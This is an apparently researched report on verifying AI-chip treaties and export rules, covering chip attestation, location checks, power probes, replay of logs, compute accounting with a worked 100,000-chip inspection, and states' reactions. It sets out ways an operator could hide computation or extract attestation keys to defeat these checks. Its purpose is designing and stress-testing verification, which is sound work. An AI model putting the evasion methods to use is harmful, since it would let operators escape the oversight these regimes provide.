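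The operator writes these labels, so they must be checked. In Baker and colleagues' design, secure boot guarantees that the chip runs system software that checks the labels against the code and the data being moved. In ordinary training, for instance, the chips regularly exchange and combine updates to the weights, and the finished weights are the main product. If memory labelled as M's weights kept changing during an "inference" job, the label would be suspect.

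The system software could run these tests on the spot, or it could sign a log of the data for the verifier to examine later on a trusted cluster. Testing on the spot avoids storing sensitive records, but a log lets the verifier apply tests devised after the job ran. The system could also check whether M had passed a required safety test before the operator deployed it.

Replay shows that M gives the recorded reply to the recorded request, but it does not rule out that the chip also did other work in the same hour. A working certificate would fill this gap because it would come from software that was running while the chip did the work.

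The tests on the labels are the weakest part of the proposal. Baker and colleagues describe recognising deliberately disguised weights and data as an open research challenge, and give no detection rates. A limited version of workload certificates exists as open-source software. Ansari found no company offering a certificate that ties each reply to its request, the model's weights and the protected hardware. The closest products are signatures that Anthropic and Google attach to a model's intermediate reasoning so that their own servers can detect changes if a customer sends the reasoning back.

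Ansari estimates that certificates for each reply are five to ten years away, and he does not rate them as adequate against any of his twelve kinds of attacker. That timing is uncertain, because his similar estimate for cryptographic proofs looked too long within two months. His low security rating is harder to dismiss, because certificates depend on the same hardware as attestation.

### From one machine to a whole cluster

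Suppose an operator has 10,000 chips and supplies valid reports from 9,000 of them. The reports can prove that those 9,000 chips exist and run certain software, but they don't show that the other 1,000 exist. A report could be missing because the chip is broken, because it is in another building or because the operator wants to hide it.

Chips that report may also be working with chips that do not. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest that each chip require a certificate from every chip it connects to, showing that the other chip runs the required software. Alternatively, the processor that coordinates a job could list the identity of every participating chip in the job's certificate. The chips would then have to keep confirming that they were still connected to the same partners, for instance by encrypting the traffic between them. In the example, if a job certificate listed 512 chips,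 the verifier could check each identity against the inventory.

Certificates can also go missing. A counter in secure storage could help detect this by rising by one each time a chip creates a certificate. If the counter stands at 412 and the operator hands over 409 certificates, three are missing. Certificates could also state the chip-hours used, so that the verifier could compare the total with the cluster's capacity.

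A stronger measure would be to make chips slow down unless they regularly received confirmation that their certificates had arrived. This would put pressure even on hidden clusters, whose chips would soon become almost useless. But whoever issued the confirmations could also disable a rival's data centres by withholding them. Baker and colleagues suggest that designated chips belonging to the operator issue the confirmations, with the verifier able to see them all but not block any.

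### Reporting a chip's location

The type of hardware report closest to wide use gives a chip's location, mainly to catch smuggling. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and it can disappear at any of these steps.

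The leading method measures how long a chip takes to answer a signal. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a nonce, and the chip signs it and sends it back. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and the signal has to go both ways, so

greatest possible distance = 200 × reply time in milliseconds ÷ 2

The signature shows which chip answered, and the response time limits how far away it can be. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 3 milliseconds, it can be no more than 300 kilometres away, which rules out mainland China. The chip is usually much closer, because cables rarely run straight and network equipment adds delay.

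Tavenner interviewed Jacob Feldgoise, who studied location checks with Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They compared physical inspections, inspections by post or video, inventory software and several kinds of geolocation, including satellite positioning. They required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and concluded that only physical inspections and signal timing met all four conditions. They also simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than signal timing in any of them.

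That result concerns cost, and signal timing is still imprecise. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), citing Tech Times, CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best. Light in fibre travels 20 miles and back in about a third of a millisecond, so even small network delays affect the location estimate. An error of 20 miles would hardly affect a search for chips that had moved from Singapore to Shanghai, but it could leave a verifier unsure whether a chip was in Singapore or across the strait in Johor Bahru, Malaysia. It would also often be too large to show which of several neighbouring data centres contained the chip.

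Nvidia's tool for this purpose, Fleet Intelligence, combines server telemetry with communication delays to check whether chips are at their authorised sites, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool. Customers would use it to verify the identity and location of their chips when the Bureau of Industry and Security audits them. Nvidia will also continue to visit customers' sites after delivery.

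Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that the software is free, so cost should not be an obstacle. Coverage is a bigger problem. Nvidia counts more than 100,000 data-centre chips in the system, while Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that it shipped nearly 4 million in 2023. The tool therefore covers the equivalent of about 2.5 per cent of one year's sales. That is also fewer than a quarter as many chips as smugglers are thought to have taken into China. Voltgrid News reports that the announcement gave no starting date or list of chip models, and that Fleet Intelligence's attestation works only on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. If the example cluster consisted of H100s, which are older, its chips could not supply this kind of signed report.

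There is disagreement over whether the law should require such tools. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require location checks on advanced chips. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* links the proposal to the Bureau's very limited resources for tracing smuggled chips. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said they could do it, though they put nothing in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). *Location Verification for AI Chips*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), had also found that a software-only version based on delays seemed feasible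 and fairly cheap. The announcement of 30 November makes the industry's objection less convincing, at least for newer chips.

A better objection is that a chip's location is weak evidence of its use. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that might be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. Signal timing would indicate the same location in both cases. Location reports therefore cannot confirm any of the five claims in the example declaration, but they can help determine whether chips that should be in the declared cluster are somewhere else. They also reveal where a country's data centres are to whoever runs the system, currently an American company that answers to American auditors.

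### If someone extracts the key

Every signed report, including a location report, is worthless if someone other than the chip can use the chip's key. In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the security company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, a physical attack using equipment costing less than $1,000. It extracted secret keys, in some cases including attestation keys, from fully updated Intel and AMD servers. Intel and AMD replied that protection against attacks requiring physical access was outside the scope of these products.

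That limit makes sense for a hospital that rents protected machines from a large cloud company and mainly fears hackers and dishonest employees. It is a serious problem for a treaty, because the operator owns the building and may be the attacker. The affected products are general-purpose processors, not AI chips, but those processors load the code and instruct the AI chips. Baker and colleagues' certificates therefore require secure boot on both kinds of chip.

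The longer record of hardware security also gives reason for doubt. Baker and colleagues report that in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security component that had a high official certification. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies for protected computing and secure start-up. Some products have improved. For example, breaking into an up-to-date iPhone is much harder now than it was ten years ago. But the security specialists Baker and colleagues interviewed said chip companies rarely invite leading outside laboratories to attack their products and are hard to persuade to accept slower chips in return for better security.

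Chipmakers can repair some flaws with new software, but flaws in the circuits usually last as long as the chip. At $30,000 for an H100, replacing the example cluster's 10,000 chips would cost $300 million. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million chips would cost $120 billion. A treaty that relied entirely on attestation could therefore become unverifiable as soon as someone published a new attack.

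### A function the maker hid

Even a chip that nobody has opened may not be trustworthy. Its designer, its manufacturer or a government with power over either could have added a hidden function, such as one that signs false reports or sends data to an outsider. A verifier may fear that a rival's domestically made chips could be used to hide forbidden work, while an operator that imports chips may fear that they could be used to spy on it, as China suspects of American chips.

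According to Cankaya and colleagues' summary of a survey by Ilhan and colleagues, a chip can be compromised through circuit designs bought from another company, during manufacture of the silicon, or when a factory assembles the finished package, and nobody can repair it afterwards. The survey found that no single inspection technique is sufficient, which leaves open whether several together would be enough.

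One of those techniques is to take a chip apart, removing its layers one at a time and photographing each with an electron microscope. Laboratories already do this, usually to investigate faults or patent disputes. Inspectors could compare the images with the declared layout, then check that the layout matches the declared circuit. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, so Baker and colleagues suggest scanning only the security components and working on several copies of the chip at once.

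The number of chips to destroy depends on where the alteration happened. If someone had altered 1 per cent of the chips after the design was finished, the sampling formula used for false records gives

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

so 300 chips, worth $9 million at the same price, would give a 95 per cent chance of including an altered one. If the hidden function were part of the design, every chip would have it and one would be enough, but the images would match the declared layout perfectly. Inspectors would then have to recognise the function among billions of transistors, and scanning more chips would not help.

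### Enclosures, open designs and separate devices

The usual safeguard against an operator that might open its own machines is a tamper-evident enclosure, a case around the server that shows whether anyone has opened it. Tamper-evident cameras can serve the same purpose. The enclosure doesn't have to keep intruders out, but inspectors do have to examine it. As with the power probes, checking a small random sample would be enough to catch an operator that had opened every server it used for a forbidden training run. Baker and colleagues list the design and manufacture of suitable enclosures as unfinished work. An enclosure would not reveal a function that was already in the chip when it left the factory.

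Open designs are meant to address that problem. If the maker publishes the circuits of the security component, both sides can search them for hidden functions. Open-source components of this kind already exist, but inspectors would have to confirm that the rest of the chip depended on the published part. The software should also be small enough to examine. Baker and colleagues note that the Linux operating system has millions of lines of code and that people found more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in it within a few years. They contrast it with hypervisors, which keep different users' work separate on one machine. Some hypervisors have only tens of thousands of lines. Proving mathematically that code meets its specification is more realistic for software that small.

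Publishing a chip's design would hurt its maker commercially, because the design is among the maker's most valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues think the loss might be smaller than it seems, partly because thieves have reportedly already taken much of the leading designs. But they concede that a full programme of disclosure, testing and repair could be slow and expensive. The programme would mostly benefit future chips, because publishing the H100's design would not change the H100s already in use.

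The remaining option is to leave the AI chips untrusted and do the checking in separate devices. A verifier can buy these devices from suppliers it trusts and run the same calculation on equipment from several makers to see whether the results differ. The devices' makers can also put security ahead of speed, which a company selling AI chips has little commercial reason to do. The optical splitters in Cankaya and colleagues' gateway remove even the need for a processor that both sides trust.

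These devices can work with chips already in service, but they observe less. An AI chip shares a package with its memory, and Baker and colleagues consider it very difficult to insert a tap between them. Taps between servers are more practical because the connections there are slower and easier to modify, but these taps would miss any work that stayed inside one server.

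## Accounting for a whole cluster, with a worked inspection

Signed chip reports, power readings and replayed logs can all be genuine and still cover only part of a cluster. Inspectors can use compute accounting to look for the rest by comparing the cluster's available chip-hours with those attributable to the declared jobs.

Suppose that the operator of model M has expanded from 10,000 chips to 100,000 and makes the same promises about customers, purposes and training. Inspectors examine one month of 30 days:

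100,000 × 24 × 30 = 72,000,000 chip-hours

The operator declares 60 million of these as inference, 8 million as permitted training and 4 million as idle time.

A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second performs 1.44 × 10¹⁸ in an hour, so the 8 million chip-hours declared for training come to about 1.15 × 10²⁵ operations, more than the declared limit of 10²⁵. The declaration can still be true, because the limit applies to each model and the operator lists four separate training runs. But if those runs were stages in training a single model, the operator's declared hours would be enough to put it over the limit.

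### The inspection in order

| Claim | Check | What raises an alarm | What settles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The site has 100,000 chips | Inspectors count chips and compare serial numbers with the inventory | A missing or unlisted chip | Purchase and repair records, then a search of the site |
| 4 million chip-hours were idle | Meters on each server's power supply | A supposedly idle server draws working power | The server's job records, then a probe on its cables |
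| 8 million went into four permitted training runs | Replay of random stretches of each run, and a check of its starting weights | A stretch does not lead to the recorded result, or one run continues another | Replay of longer stretches; one total for linked runs |
| 60 million went into inference with M | Replay of 3,200 random records | More mismatches than the agreed rate | Stricter replay on the operator's type of chip |
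| Nothing is missing | Compute accounting | At least 2 per cent of chip-hours unexplained | Fault records, new speed measurements, extra probes |
| The customers are genuine | The customer files behind the sampled records | An owner whom inspectors cannot confirm | Direct contact with the customer |
| The purposes are civilian | A classifier on the trusted cluster, with flags counted by account | An account with far more flags than chance would produce | The account's surrounding sessions |

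Baker and colleagues point out that a verifier can check several claims in parallel. Inspectors still have to settle the number of chips before the final sum, because 1,000 unlisted chips would add 720,000 chip-hours missing from the declaration. They also have to finish the replay checks before the sum, because otherwise the operator could account for its chip-hours with work that never took place.

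To replay training, the trusted cluster loads a snapshot of the weights, trains on the next stretch of recorded data and compares the result with the following snapshot. If each run had to start from random numbers that the operator could not choose, inspectors could also confirm that no run continued another. A run that adapts M has to start from M's weights, so the two sides would need to agree in advance whether its operations count towards M's total.

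The power probes do not need a classifier trained to recognise training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested Scher and Thiergart's idea of matching readings to the signature of permitted work, using 23.4 hours of recordings from one Nvidia H200. His detector learned only from inference and idle time, yet it flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second windows that contained training, including training under five disguises. When it ran as a continuous monitor, it raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. If that rate were typical, 1,000 probes would raise about 82,000 false alarms in a month, so inspectors would have to look for alarms that cluster in time or place. The experiment used a very small model and did not test an operator who adapted to the detector.

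The monitor can fail if the recording of permitted work it relies on is flawed. When the recording left out idle time, the monitor raised an alarm during 99.97 per cent of idle time, which inspectors would notice at once. With another flawed recording, it missed all 188 hidden training episodes and raised no alarms on declared work. Inspectors can expose this kind of failure by running some training themselves and checking whether the monitor flags it. The working monitor flagged all of the known training, while the flawed one flagged 0.17 per cent. Kimpson found that this test would still miss some faults, so inspectors also need to supervise the original recording closely.

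### Adding up the chip-hours

Nobody can simply read off from outside how many operations a chip has performed. Baker and colleagues describe three ways to estimate how much of a cluster's time the declared work explains. The simplest assumes that the operator ran its jobs efficiently:

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a job achieves. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so the rate of 4 × 10¹⁴ assumes 40 per cent utilisation. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) uses the same relation in reverse to estimate a cloud customer's computation from its billed hours and a default utilisation.

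The verifier could instead convert energy use into operations. But the strictest bound on undeclared work that Kimpson and colleagues found is 5.9 per cent of a machine's capacity, almost three times the 2 per cent margin in the example. With fewer restrictions, the room for undeclared work is largest when declared work fills about 40 per cent of the machine, and it disappears when declared work fills the whole machine, because no time is left. The remaining method is to match each chip's physical signature to a confirmed job and count the hours that match.

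Suppose the inspectors assume efficient operation for inference and training and use meters for idle time. At 2,000 tokens a second, a chip produces 7.2 million tokens an hour. Their results, in millions of chip-hours, are:

| Work | Declared | Evidence | Explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | 60.00 | 424 trillion logged tokens ÷ 7.2 million an hour | 58.89 |
| Training | 8.00 | 1.11 × 10²⁵ operations ÷ 1.44 × 10¹⁸ an hour | 7.71 |
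| Idle | 4.00 | Power meters | 3.96 |
| Total | 72.00 | | 70.56 |

The difference is 1.44 million chip-hours, or 2 per cent, which is just enough to raise an alarm.

### Why an honest operator may fall short

Utilisation is the largest source of error. According to Baker and colleagues, it ranges from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent, depending on the job, the hardware and the software. If the inspectors thought an efficient operator could get 2,200 tokens a second from each chip, the same log would account for only 53.5 million chip-hours, and the gap would grow from 2 to 9.4 per cent. Underestimating the maximum rate is more dangerous. If the inspectors set it at 2,000 when the operator could reach 2,200, they would credit inference with more than 5 million chip-hours it had not used.

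Baker and colleagues therefore recommend a high estimate, with technical help for honest operators who cannot reach it. Some services are inefficient for good reasons, for example because their customers want very fast replies. Conditions in the building also affect speed. Meta reported that Llama 3's training speed varied by 1 to 2 per cent with the time of day, which is about as much as the whole margin.

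Training software often repeats a calculation because this can be faster than fetching a stored result. A run that repeats its entire forward pass performs about a third more operations than the training requires. That would add 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations across the operator's four runs, so a verifier that confused required operations with total operations could make an error larger than the violation it was looking for.

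Thousands of customers may innocently ask M the same question, so a log can legitimately contain duplicates. But if the chips did not run every copy, the log accounts for more chip-hours than the work took. If 1 per cent of the logged inference was never run, this would hide about 590,000 chip-hours. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting near-identical entries, reproducing intermediate results and searching the code for steps that contribute nothing, which they consider the hardest of the three. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), which proposes signed receipts for each job, acknowledges that ensuring a job's declared inputs do not bring in extra computation is a related open problem.

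Faults make an honest operator look worse. When a training run crashes, the chips have to repeat everything since the last snapshot, but the final record contains that work only once. If a run on 10,000 chips crashed 25 times in the month and lost an hour each time, it would leave 250,000 chip-hours unexplained.

The declaration also has no line for work other than AI. A drug company might use the chips to simulate molecules, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that power readings alone cannot distinguish such simulations from AI training. The operator should declare these jobs separately. Inspectors could then replay a simulation between two saved states, much as they replay training, or the operator could run the simulation on ordinary processors instead. Inspectors could also consider whether the declared work is plausible. Baker and colleagues, for example, would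 be suspicious of a major AI company that claimed to have spent $1 billion of computing on weather simulations.

### What fits into 2 per cent

The missing hours are equivalent to 2,000 chips working all month. They would be enough for either of these:

1,440,000 × 3,600 × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 2 × 10²⁴ training operations

1,440,000 × 3,600 × 2,000 ≈ 10 trillion output tokens

The training would reach only a fifth of the limit for one model, but the tokens would make about 21 billion replies of 500 tokens each, a very large undeclared service. A margin narrow enough for a rule on training can therefore be much too wide for a rule on use.

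Even for training, a 2 per cent margin is narrow enough for only a few months. If the same share went missing every month and all went into one model, the model would pass 10²⁵ operations in the fifth month. To rule this out over the six months of the original declaration, the margin would have to be below about 1.6 per cent. For the original cluster of 10,000 chips, 16 per cent would have been enough, so the margin has to shrink as clusters grow. Inspectors also have to add the missing operations to the largest declared run, since a run declared at 9 × 10²⁴ would break the limit with 2 × 10²⁴ more.

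A customer could also divide its work among several cloud providers, which is why *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests that providers share information. Five clusters like this one, each with 2 per cent of its compute unaccounted for, could together reach the training limit in a month.

No realistic margin is narrow enough to verify the customer list. A hidden military user with 0.1 per cent of M's traffic would need about 60,000 chip-hours, a twenty-fourth of the gap. Gateways on the cables are more useful, because replies to an outside customer have to leave the building. The 21 billion undeclared replies would make up about 2.4 per cent of all outgoing replies, so 3,200 random checks of the hashed traffic would almost certainly include some of them. Work whose results stay inside, such as research by AI agents, would produce far less outgoing traffic to sample.

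### Violations that pass every technical check

Even if the operator explained every chip-hour and every replay matched, inspectors could still miss military use of M. Staff at a real university might use M for a military contract but describe the work as civilian research. The log would be accurate, and only the stated purpose would be false. Another customer might be a front, a properly registered company that passes M's answers to an army. Its file could pass inspection because everything in it was correct.

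The operator could also run a copy of M somewhere else without changing the accounting of the cluster's 72 million chip-hours. Cankaya and colleagues exclude undeclared computers from their gateway design. Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep a model's weights inside the data centre and then monitoring that data centre closely. This is promising against thieves, but here the operator is under suspicion, so the verifier would need some control, from the day the operator finished training M, over how the weights could leave.

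Scher and Thiergart would find undeclared sites by tracking chips from the factory rather than searching for secret buildings, because the supply chain for advanced chips is narrow and newer training methods let many small sites work as one. Baker and colleagues would verify the location and owner of a random sample of chips from manufacture to destruction. Infrared images can also help find large data centres, which give off a lot of heat.

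These methods suit sites with thousands of chips, but a copy of M for one military unit might need only a few dozen. Baker and colleagues calculate that 100 high-end gaming cards have as much computing power as 33 H100s. A verifier that wanted to find every copy that small would have to monitor consumer hardware.

### What people add

Someone has to sign the military contract, set up the front company or install the second copy of M, and that person knows things that meters can't measure. Baker and colleagues propose whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence as ways to learn what such people know.

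Large AI projects have many potential whistleblowers. The papers on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Gemini list 287, 529 and 1,254 contributors, and these counts probably omit many of the staff who build and maintain data centres. The engineers who ran the jobs and the cluster's managers might be able to explain the missing 1.44 million chip-hours, while builders, guards, electricity suppliers and accountants might know about an undeclared site.

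A potential whistleblower may be under surveillance, so Baker and colleagues would have the operator regularly send relevant employees to an office that the verifier secures. All visits would last equally long, so that the operator could not tell who had talked. Employees could read the parts of the declaration that concern their own work, on a screen hidden from both sides' officials, and say whether those parts were true. Otherwise, an engineer might know that 2,000 chips were busy but not that the operator had declared them idle. The verifier could also offer whistleblowers money, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. The commission reported awarding them about $600 million in 2023. To discourage invented accusations, the verifier could pay only after confirming a report independently.

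Interviews may reveal a violation even if no interviewee wants to disclose it, because people who have agreed to lie may contradict one another. Baker and colleagues propose limiting questions to agreed topics to protect secrets, and they advise against developing better lie detectors because governments could abuse them. Intelligence agencies can work without the operator's cooperation, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from them. But other states may find an agency's evidence hard to check.

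How well these methods work depends on how many people know about the violation. If each of them has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, independently of the others, there is a 95 per cent chance of at least one report when 300 people know and a 5 per cent chance when five do. A large hidden training run might involve hundreds of people. Serving a front customer might involve five, whom a state would choose for their loyalty. Baker and colleagues therefore doubt that these methods would be robust against small deployments. They also warn that automation could reduce the number of human witnesses, though people would probably still build and maintain the data centres. Operators could train the AI systems that replace engineers to report violations, but someone could remove that training.

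### When two checks fail together

Harack and colleagues regard every verification tool as imperfect and expect states to combine several. How much a second check adds depends on why the first one failed. Suppose two checks each miss 20 per cent of violations. If their failures are unrelated, the share that escapes both is

0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04

or 4 per cent. But if the second check misses 80 per cent of the violations that escaped the first, 16 per cent escape both. The second check has then raised the detection rate only from 80 to 84 per cent.

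Several checks in the worked inspection share weaknesses. Replay and compute accounting use the same log and trusted cluster, so a fault in that cluster could spoil both. A chip's signed telemetry and its attestation both depend on secrets inside that chip. A probe on a cable and a meter on the building both measure power, so a job that looks ordinary on one is more likely to look ordinary on the other. Whistleblowing and interviews rely on the same employees, and neither is likely to work if the few who know are loyal.

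A power meter and a network tap are closer to independent, because one measures energy and the other records data. But both are in the operator's building, so one lapse in physical security could expose both to tampering. Separate suppliers, enclosures and inspection teams would reduce this risk.

Some checks strengthen others. Tampering with hardware takes specialists, each of whom is another potential witness. One academic told Baker and colleagues that the United States has about 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, including graduate students. A verifier might be able to identify most of the leading ones and give them a chance to report a violation.

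### Settling the missing hours

A gap of 2 per cent could mean a hidden service, a month of crashes or a poor estimate of M's speed. The inspectors would first ask for clarification, perhaps through a permanent commission of experts, a kind of body that studies of arms control have found useful. Suppose the operator produces crash and repair records for 500,000 chip-hours, and the inspectors confirm a sample of them against the power readings. That leaves 940,000 chip-hours, or 1.3 per cent, unexplained.

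The inspectors could then replay more records, move probes to the servers with the weakest documentation and measure M's speed again. If the true speed were 1,980 tokens a second instead of 2,000, the log would account for another 595,000 chip-hours, leaving 345,000, or just under 0.5 per cent, unexplained. The International Atomic Energy Agency does something similar when it re-establishes the physical inventory of a nuclear site. The work is slow and expensive, which gives operators a reason to keep good records.

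If the gap had stayed at 2 per cent, the verifier could have asked for tests that release more than a yes or no, or for people to examine the declared code and data directly, starting with the operator's own staff. In an extreme case, it could demand a pause. That would stop any continuing violation on the declared chips, but it would cost the operator about $39 million a day in revenue, based on Cankaya's estimate of $100,000 a day for every 256 chips. The two sides could also agree in advance that refusing to cooperate is itself a violation.

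The remaining 345,000 chip-hours would still be enough for about 2.5 trillion tokens, so the inspectors should carry them forward instead of starting each month from zero. Six months with the same result would total about 3 × 10²⁴ training operations, less than a third of the limit. An operator whose total kept growing might be unlucky, or might be keeping each month's violation within the margin. For such cases Baker and colleagues suggest a partial penalty, so that repeated ambiguous findings have consequences even though no single one is treated as proof.

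## What states would accept and what they would refuse

To account for a cluster of 100,000 chips, inspectors would have to count hardware, clamp probes to cables and replay customers' requests. No government has yet let a rival do any of this, so the evidence about what governments would accept is indirect. It comes from earlier weapons inspections and from governments' reactions to milder measures, mostly American export rules.

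### What an operator has to lose

The weights of a leading model might fill one terabyte, which fits on a single drive. A rival that stole them would get the model without the large cost of developing it. The trusted cluster has to load M's weights to replay a reply, so it is an obvious target for theft.

Restricting what leaves the trusted cluster protects the weights very well. If the cluster releases one yes-or-no answer for each of 3,200 sampled records, the verifier receives 400 bytes, while the weights take up a trillion bytes. The restriction protects military secrets much less, because they can be very short. Forty-three yes-or-no answers are enough to identify one ten-metre square anywhere on Earth. An army would therefore want to approve every question as well as limit the number of answers. It might even object to releasing a count of its requests, since a rise could reveal that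 an operation was coming.

Another fear is a foreign off switch, which could stop a country's hospitals and banks along with its AI laboratories.

Inspectors may also be spies. In January 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government. The UN replaced the inspection body later that year.

The verifier's main fear is that it might slow its own AI programme because of a declaration that turns out to be untrue. In an agreement between two AI powers, each would be both operator and verifier, so each government would want inspections to be strict abroad but lenient at home.

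### How far each check intrudes

The table ranks the main checks roughly from the least to the most intrusive.

| Check | What the verifier receives | What the operator must trust | What the verifier must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public records and satellite images | What is already visible | Nothing new | That large sites are visible |
| Meter on the building's power supply | Total power over time | That the readings reveal little | That no other supply feeds the chips |
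| Slow cables between groups of chips | The network layout | Inspectors who visit the site | That no hidden connections exist |
| Signed chip reports | Software fingerprints, perhaps a location | The chipmaker and its government | The same chipmaker |
| Network taps | Hashes of the traffic | Optical parts that it can examine | That all traffic passes a tap |
| Probes inside servers | Detailed power readings | Inspectors beside its machines | That the probes stay in place |
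| Samples of customer files | Names and owners | The inspectors' discretion | The documents behind the files |
| Replay on a trusted cluster | Agreed answers about sampled records | That nothing else leaves the cluster | That the cluster computes honestly |
| People reading code and conversations | The contents | The readers | That the operator withheld nothing |

Signed chip reports rank fairly high because they contain no customer data. But they are the only check in the table that requires both sides to trust the same company, which is subject to its home government. China's behaviour suggests that it cares more about this than about how much data a check reveals.

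### China's questions about the H20

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over concerns that its H20 chips could be tracked and turned off remotely (CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*). The H20 is a less powerful chip designed for the Chinese market, and the US government had allowed sales to resume about two weeks earlier. Nvidia replied that its chips had no "backdoors" that would let anyone access or control them remotely.

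The regulator cited China's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, and asked Nvidia for an explanation with supporting documents. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* notes that Chinese law does not usually treat a summons as a penalty. But in the following months the authorities discouraged Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's chips.

Quartz's *China questions Nvidia over fears of security risks with its H20 chip* reports that China's cyberspace regulator referred to the Chip Security Act, the American bill that would require location checks. The official account, Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), also mentions American lawmakers' calls for tracking. China was thus objecting to a check that Congress had only proposed and that would not have involved reading anyone's conversations.

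China probably had motives besides security. It wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, and according to Quartz, the US commerce secretary had spoken of keeping China "addicted" to American technology. Even so, the episode makes it hard to imagine China accepting a scheme in which the chips it uses report to an American company.

### The American rule seen from abroad

The November 2026 rule on remote access gave several governments a reason to state their positions. It restricts serving Chinese companies and requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Stan reports that companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports.

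China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" and "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning the use of one country's law beyond its borders (Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026)). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures to protect China's "national sovereignty, security and development interests", but also asked for consultation (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026)). In June, the same ministry had responded less harshly to an earlier American measure, urging Washington to correct its "erroneous practices" (Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026)).

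Singapore's response was much more accommodating. *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026) quotes two ministries as saying that Singapore does not condone companies using their ties to the country to get around other countries' laws. The ministries were asking Washington how Singaporean companies could have "trusted access" to chips. *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses* (Ng, 2026) reports that Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, sought the same access for legitimate businesses.

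But Singapore also had grievances. Garekar expects the rule to impose strict licensing on local data centre operators while giving American cloud companies exemptions. In a separate investigation into servers that may have reached buyers under false declarations, Singapore's home affairs ministry complained that American investigators had done little to help despite repeated requests. A government that has to audit its companies for another country's benefit will expect information in return.

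Malaysia told its data centres to comply with US AI chip rules. It has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026), so it would lose a great deal if the supply of chips stopped.

Brazil's federal government began to assess the impact of the US licence requirement for chips, which could affect a supercomputer it plans to buy and private data centres it encourages with a special programme (Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026)). Queiroz (2026), in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil por suspeita de desvio*, stresses that the rule lets Washington approve or refuse each sale by its own criteria, but is not an embargo. Washington never explained why it had listed Brazil, according to The Brazilian Report's *Washington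 makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026), which suggests the most likely reason is a project under construction in the port of Pecém, where TikTok has planned a data centre.

These reactions show that countries dependent on American chips will tolerate customer checks they had no part in writing. They are weaker evidence about China, because its ministries were objecting to a rule that one country imposed and that took something away from Chinese companies. Neither ministry discussed whether China would accept inspections that also applied to American data centres.

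### Military customers and their suppliers

Governments may reject limits on how they use AI, even from their own suppliers. In February 2026 the US Defense Department demanded that Anthropic, whose Claude models it used on classified networks, permit all lawful uses. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that an adversary might exploit for sabotage. Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

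The court case also showed how little a supplier may see of how its model is used. Anthropic stated that it could not read what military users typed into Claude on classified systems or switch the model off there. If so, its two exclusions depended on the department keeping its word. OpenAI, which reached an agreement with the department at about the same time, described an arrangement with more oversight. Its models would run only in the cloud, behind its own safety filters, and some of its security-cleared staff would be involved. Those employees might notice a prohibited use, but their clearances would bar them from telling a foreign verifier.

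If M's developer gave a copy of the model to a classified network, checks on the declared cluster would not reveal it. The customer list should therefore name every organisation that has received M's weights, as well as those that send requests to the cluster.

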